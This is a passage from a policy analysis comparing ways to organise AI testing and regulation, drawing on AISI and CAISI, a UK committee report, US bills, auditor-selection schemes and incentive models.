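Here α is the share of the measured result that the worker receives, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and σ<sup>2</sup> is how noisy the measurement is. If r × c equals 1, a fairly clear measurement with σ<sup>2</sup> = 1 justifies an α of 0.5. A very noisy one with σ<sup>2</sup> = 9 justifies only 0.1, because a larger share would mostly reward luck.

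If one worker does both tasks, and an hour on either is equally tiring for the worker and equally useful to the employer, the worker will spend every hour on the task that pays 0.5. To get both done, the employer has to pay the same rate for each. If nobody can measure the second task at all, its rate is zero, and the rate for the first may have to be zero too. A flat salary can therefore be better than a bonus even when part of the work is easy to measure, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. An employer with two workers can give one the measurable task with a strong bonus, and the other the unmeasurable task with a flat salary.

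A testing institute's rewards are mostly money, attention and political support. Ministers can easily count how many new models it tested before release, but they can't easily tell whether it has developed a method that rival states would trust in a dispute, or whether the public's confidence in AI is justified. A regulator has a similar problem, because the products it delays are more visible than the accidents it prevents.

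Suppose an institute has 100 staff and two jobs, and the value of each job is ten times the square root of the number of people doing it. If ministers reward only rapid testing, and all 100 people work on it, the total value is 10 × √100 = 100. Two separate bodies of 50, each doing one job, would produce 2 × 10 × √50, or about 141. They could lose half their staff time to duplicated work before the total fell back to 100. But a single institute that divided its staff evenly would also produce 141, without the duplication. The case for splitting therefore depends on ministers being unable to keep themselves from over-rewarding rapid testing, the more visible job.

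The model also gives a reason to keep some jobs together. If work on one task makes another easier, rewarding the first can help the second. This applies to building and running a good hacking test, which helps inspectors, regulators and intelligence officials. But better rewards for effort won't settle whether to publish the result, because that conflict is over what should happen.

### What a split costs

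Specialists are the main expense. Suppose a credible laboratory needs 20 specialists each in hacking, biology and safeguards. One laboratory would need 60 people and two would need 120, more than AISI's whole staff in spring 2026. Two agencies that shared a laboratory and had ten technical advisers each would need 80. CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff, so on these assumptions it could not staff even one laboratory.

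A single institute can also spread its technical staff too thinly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call these staff AISI's most critical asset and argue that AISI should avoid work in which it adds nothing unique, such as funding research.

A split can also stop information from reaching the people who need it. Britain already has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Four digital regulators formed a cooperation forum in 2020 and have built joint teams to share knowledge. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, argued that legal channels for sharing information would stop large companies from "running one regulator against another". These bodies regulate uses of AI and don't test unreleased models, but a new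 AI regulator would need the same kind of channels to share information with AISI.

Agencies may also fight over responsibilities. In June 2026 the White House put the NSA in charge of measuring hacking ability, although CAISI was already testing for it. The White House also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. A law that divides the jobs between agencies would reduce such fights only if it also made clear who does what.

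Some duplicate testing is worth paying for. If two laboratories each miss a dangerous flaw 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because testing institutes share software and methods and their mistakes would overlap. A second laboratory could still catch simple errors.

### Guardrails for Growth

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against the risks of advanced AI. The government lacks legal powers to access models and to restrict or stop their deployment. Developers do not have to get their safety claims independently checked, and they have no general duty to report incidents. Other gaps concern undefined risk thresholds, weak controls on models that developers use internally, and irreversible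 releases.

The MPs praised AISI but did not ask for it to become the regulator. According to SCL, a British association for technology law, the MPs want ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new statutory regulator would enforce the requirements. The regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training or testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services. A significant change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

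The division would spare scientists from deciding how much risk the public should bear, and let AISI keep working with developers on repairs without itself threatening them with penalties. The committee also thinks everyone affected should know "who sets the limits, on what evidence, with what right of challenge".

However, it would protect developers' goodwill less than it first appears. A developer deciding what to tell AISI cares whether a finding could delay its product, and it makes little difference whether AISI or a separate regulator orders the delay. In the earlier hypothetical about the access bargain, the developer would still refuse to cooperate, and a legal order would secure access to the model but not help from the developer's engineers.

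Parliament could partly solve this by specifying what AISI passes on to the regulator. AISI could receive reports of near misses in confidence, as NASA does from pilots, and pass on only general lessons. Evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would have to go to the regulator immediately. Companies and officials would argue about cases in between, so the bill would need to set out who decides them.

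If ministers judge each model after seeing its results, instead of publishing thresholds in advance, companies will lobby them, as several did in Washington in June. Published thresholds would not solve the problem of jurisdiction. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and are beyond Britain's legal reach.

A subtler risk is that AISI could acquire a promotional job. The committee hopes that Britain will become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British firms become trusted providers, certified by UKAS, the national accreditation service. They accept that this change would need a deliberate political decision. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, already gives such firms common tools. Such help could produce more good testers, but an institute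 that helped to build the industry might find it harder to say publicly that the industry's tests didn't work.

Other British proposals would give more of the jobs to one body. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI itself to become an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants a single statutory body to oversee the whole AI supply chain, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. This body would write codes of practice, receive concerns and impose sanctions. Existing regulators told the committee that they preferred a coordinating body, because experts on medicines or broadcasting understand how AI is used in their fields better than a general AI regulator would.

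The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious about timing. It accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI but notes that the science and standards are still immature. One option is to give ministers interim powers and create the regulator in a later bill. That would be faster, but interim powers can last for years, and the minister who wants AI investment would also be in charge of restricting AI products.

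The government had not announced a formal response by early December. Select committee reports normally get a government response within two months, which in this case would be by mid-January 2027. The government's earlier statements leave room for either outcome. In April the AI minister, Narayan, told MPs that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them and that AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

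Burnham's announcements on 30 November, twelve days after the report, were mainly about international agreement and cooperation with companies. 10 Downing Street quoted him as saying that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. That fits the committee's view that ministers should set the limits, but it does not commit him to a regulator.

### American bills and the White House accord

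CAISI needs a firmer legal position before Congress can sensibly divide its work. The table lists the main federal proposals, which differ in how much they would change.

| Proposal | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Writes CAISI's role into law, raises its funding to $20 million and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | Last reported step: a House committee considered it in late June |
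| Great American AI Act | Authorises $100 million, moves CAISI out of NIST and has it license private auditors | A discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Makes the largest developers hire licensed auditors, who report to federal overseers | Introduced in July; a sponsor was rewriting it |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Accredits auditors and assigns them to developers | A think-tank proposal from September |
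| White House accord | Companies adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed on 29 September; voluntary and unenforceable |

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest proposal. A House rule stops its sponsors from authorising more than $20 million, Transformer reported. With that money, CAISI could do roughly its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more", said Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. A statute would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the institute. It would not force developers to cooperate or, by itself, prevent the sudden leadership changes CAISI went through in 2026.

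The act's proposed study would consider moving CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to a different department. They worry that Commerce's mission of helping American business grow may conflict with testing American products for danger. Critics once made a similar complaint about the Atomic Energy Commission.

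Each department that might house CAISI is suited to a different job. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets, so CAISI would probably do more threat assessment there. But the department also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role, and it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department (the Pentagon) would offer military expertise, but CAISI would be much less open there. The State Department is suited to working on agreements with other countries, but it has less technical capacity. Moving CAISI would therefore replace one conflict with another unless Congress also protected its right to publish.

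The FRONTIER Act had the most recent activity. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, was rewriting it. The Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits related to AI systems that help build new models.

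Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both houses in November, which improves the prospects for stricter rules. But President Trump could veto them, and the new majority is already arguing over jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to keep their own committees' authority.

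The White House preferred self-policing. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It could still help if the companies hired demanding auditors and published their findings, because investors and customers would notice a company that did neither. But a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it, but that is not a substitute for a supervisor with legal powers.

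### Who chooses the auditor?

Supporters of private auditing think specialist firms can keep up with AI better than a government agency. The law professor Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Dean Ball has proposed a related system, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets a state agency approve up to five such organisations in a pilot. Certified developers will have some help in court, but not complete protection from liability.

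Suitable firms already exist. Hurel and colleagues list METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and Irregular, which specialises in hacking tests. Hurel and colleagues also propose matching security controls to the type of access a tester gets, from asking a model questions to examining its weights or training data. This would help private firms get deeper access, since developers often refuse it on security grounds.

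The main difficulty is that developers would usually choose and pay their auditors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this rewards auditors for being lenient. For example, if five licensed auditors had a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance of catching a certain flaw, a developer that wanted an easy audit would choose the first. If somebody else assigned the auditors at random, the average chance would be 70%. The difference would probably grow over time, because stricter auditors would lose customers when developers could choose, and would have to relax their standards or close.

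The institute's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to examine a model carefully and charge more for a dangerous one. This should work reasonably well for ordinary losses such as stolen data, but much less well for a catastrophe larger than any insurer could pay for. The nuclear industry faced this limit in the 1950s, when private insurers would offer only about $60 million of liability cover per reactor. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability.

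The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to keep auditors but stop developers from choosing them. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from the industry and assign a firm to each audit. This deals directly with lenient auditing. But the fee system would be opt-in, so a developer that feared a bad audit could stay out unless the law or its customers gave it a reason to join.

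The proposal also responds to a change in American law. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less independent, so a new testing agency would face more partisan pressure than its predecessors did. The older agencies also face this pressure now, and in 2025 Trump dismissed one member of the NRC and one of the NTSB. A clearinghouse would spread the technical judgements among private firms, but the president could still influence which firms it accredited.

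### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways to organise the work. The entries are judgements and assume that each government funds the design adequately.

| | One body | One body with internal walls | Separate bodies sharing a laboratory | Private evaluators under public supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Simple for developers, but any power to punish discourages openness | As for one body, unless developers trust the wall | A regulator can compel access while the laboratory works with engineers | Developers grant it under a licence or contract; more outsiders handle models |
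| Secrecy | Easy to control, because few people hold the model | Good, if staff respect the wall | Requires rules on which agency sees each result | Weakest for tests that use classified knowledge |
| Publication | At risk whenever it would harm another job | Better, if a protected office decides | Strongest, if the law gives the laboratory its own duty to publish | Depends on the licence, since clients will often prefer silence |
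| Sharing abroad | Limited by the most secret job | Possible from the unclassified side | Each agency can make its own agreements | Easy for public models, hard for state secrets |
| Cost | Lowest | Slightly higher | Moderate | Partly on developers, but the supervisor still needs experts |

A single body is the quickest to set up and makes the most efficient use of specialists. The EU has chosen roughly this design, and ControlAI's proposal would give Britain something similar. The design's greatest weakness is that one director can settle every conflict in private. If the director withholds a finding to keep a developer's cooperation, there might be no other official with the evidence to object. A duty to publish, with narrow exceptions, would help, though the director would still judge when an exception applied.

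Internal walls would let a government protect, for instance, the staff who decide on publication from those who negotiate access. A minister could set them up without a new law. The Atomic Energy Commission's internal walls from 1961 to 1974 are a serious warning, because they did not extend to the people at the top or the research budget. An institute of about a hundred people may also need the same few experts on both sides. Walls would be more credible if each side had its own budget and staff could complain to an outside panel.

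Separate bodies with a shared laboratory come closest to the arrangement Congress made for nuclear research in 1974. The British committee's plan could develop into this design if AISI served the regulator, the intelligence agencies and the public as separate customers. But whoever controls the laboratory's budget and timetable could divert resources from one customer to another. Threat assessors with an urgent request would probably win most arguments over scarce staff. A partial remedy, based on the 1974 law, is to give the regulator its own money to buy tests. Parliament would also have to settle who owns each result, or the old dispute over publication would continue inside the laboratory.

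Private evaluators could add people and methods that governments can't afford, and several firms could check one another's work. Assigning them neutrally would remove much of their incentive to please developers. The harder objection is that governments like this design partly because they lack experts, yet they can't supervise it without experts who can recognise a bad audit. The FAA was in roughly this position when it relied on Boeing's engineers to certify the 737 MAX.
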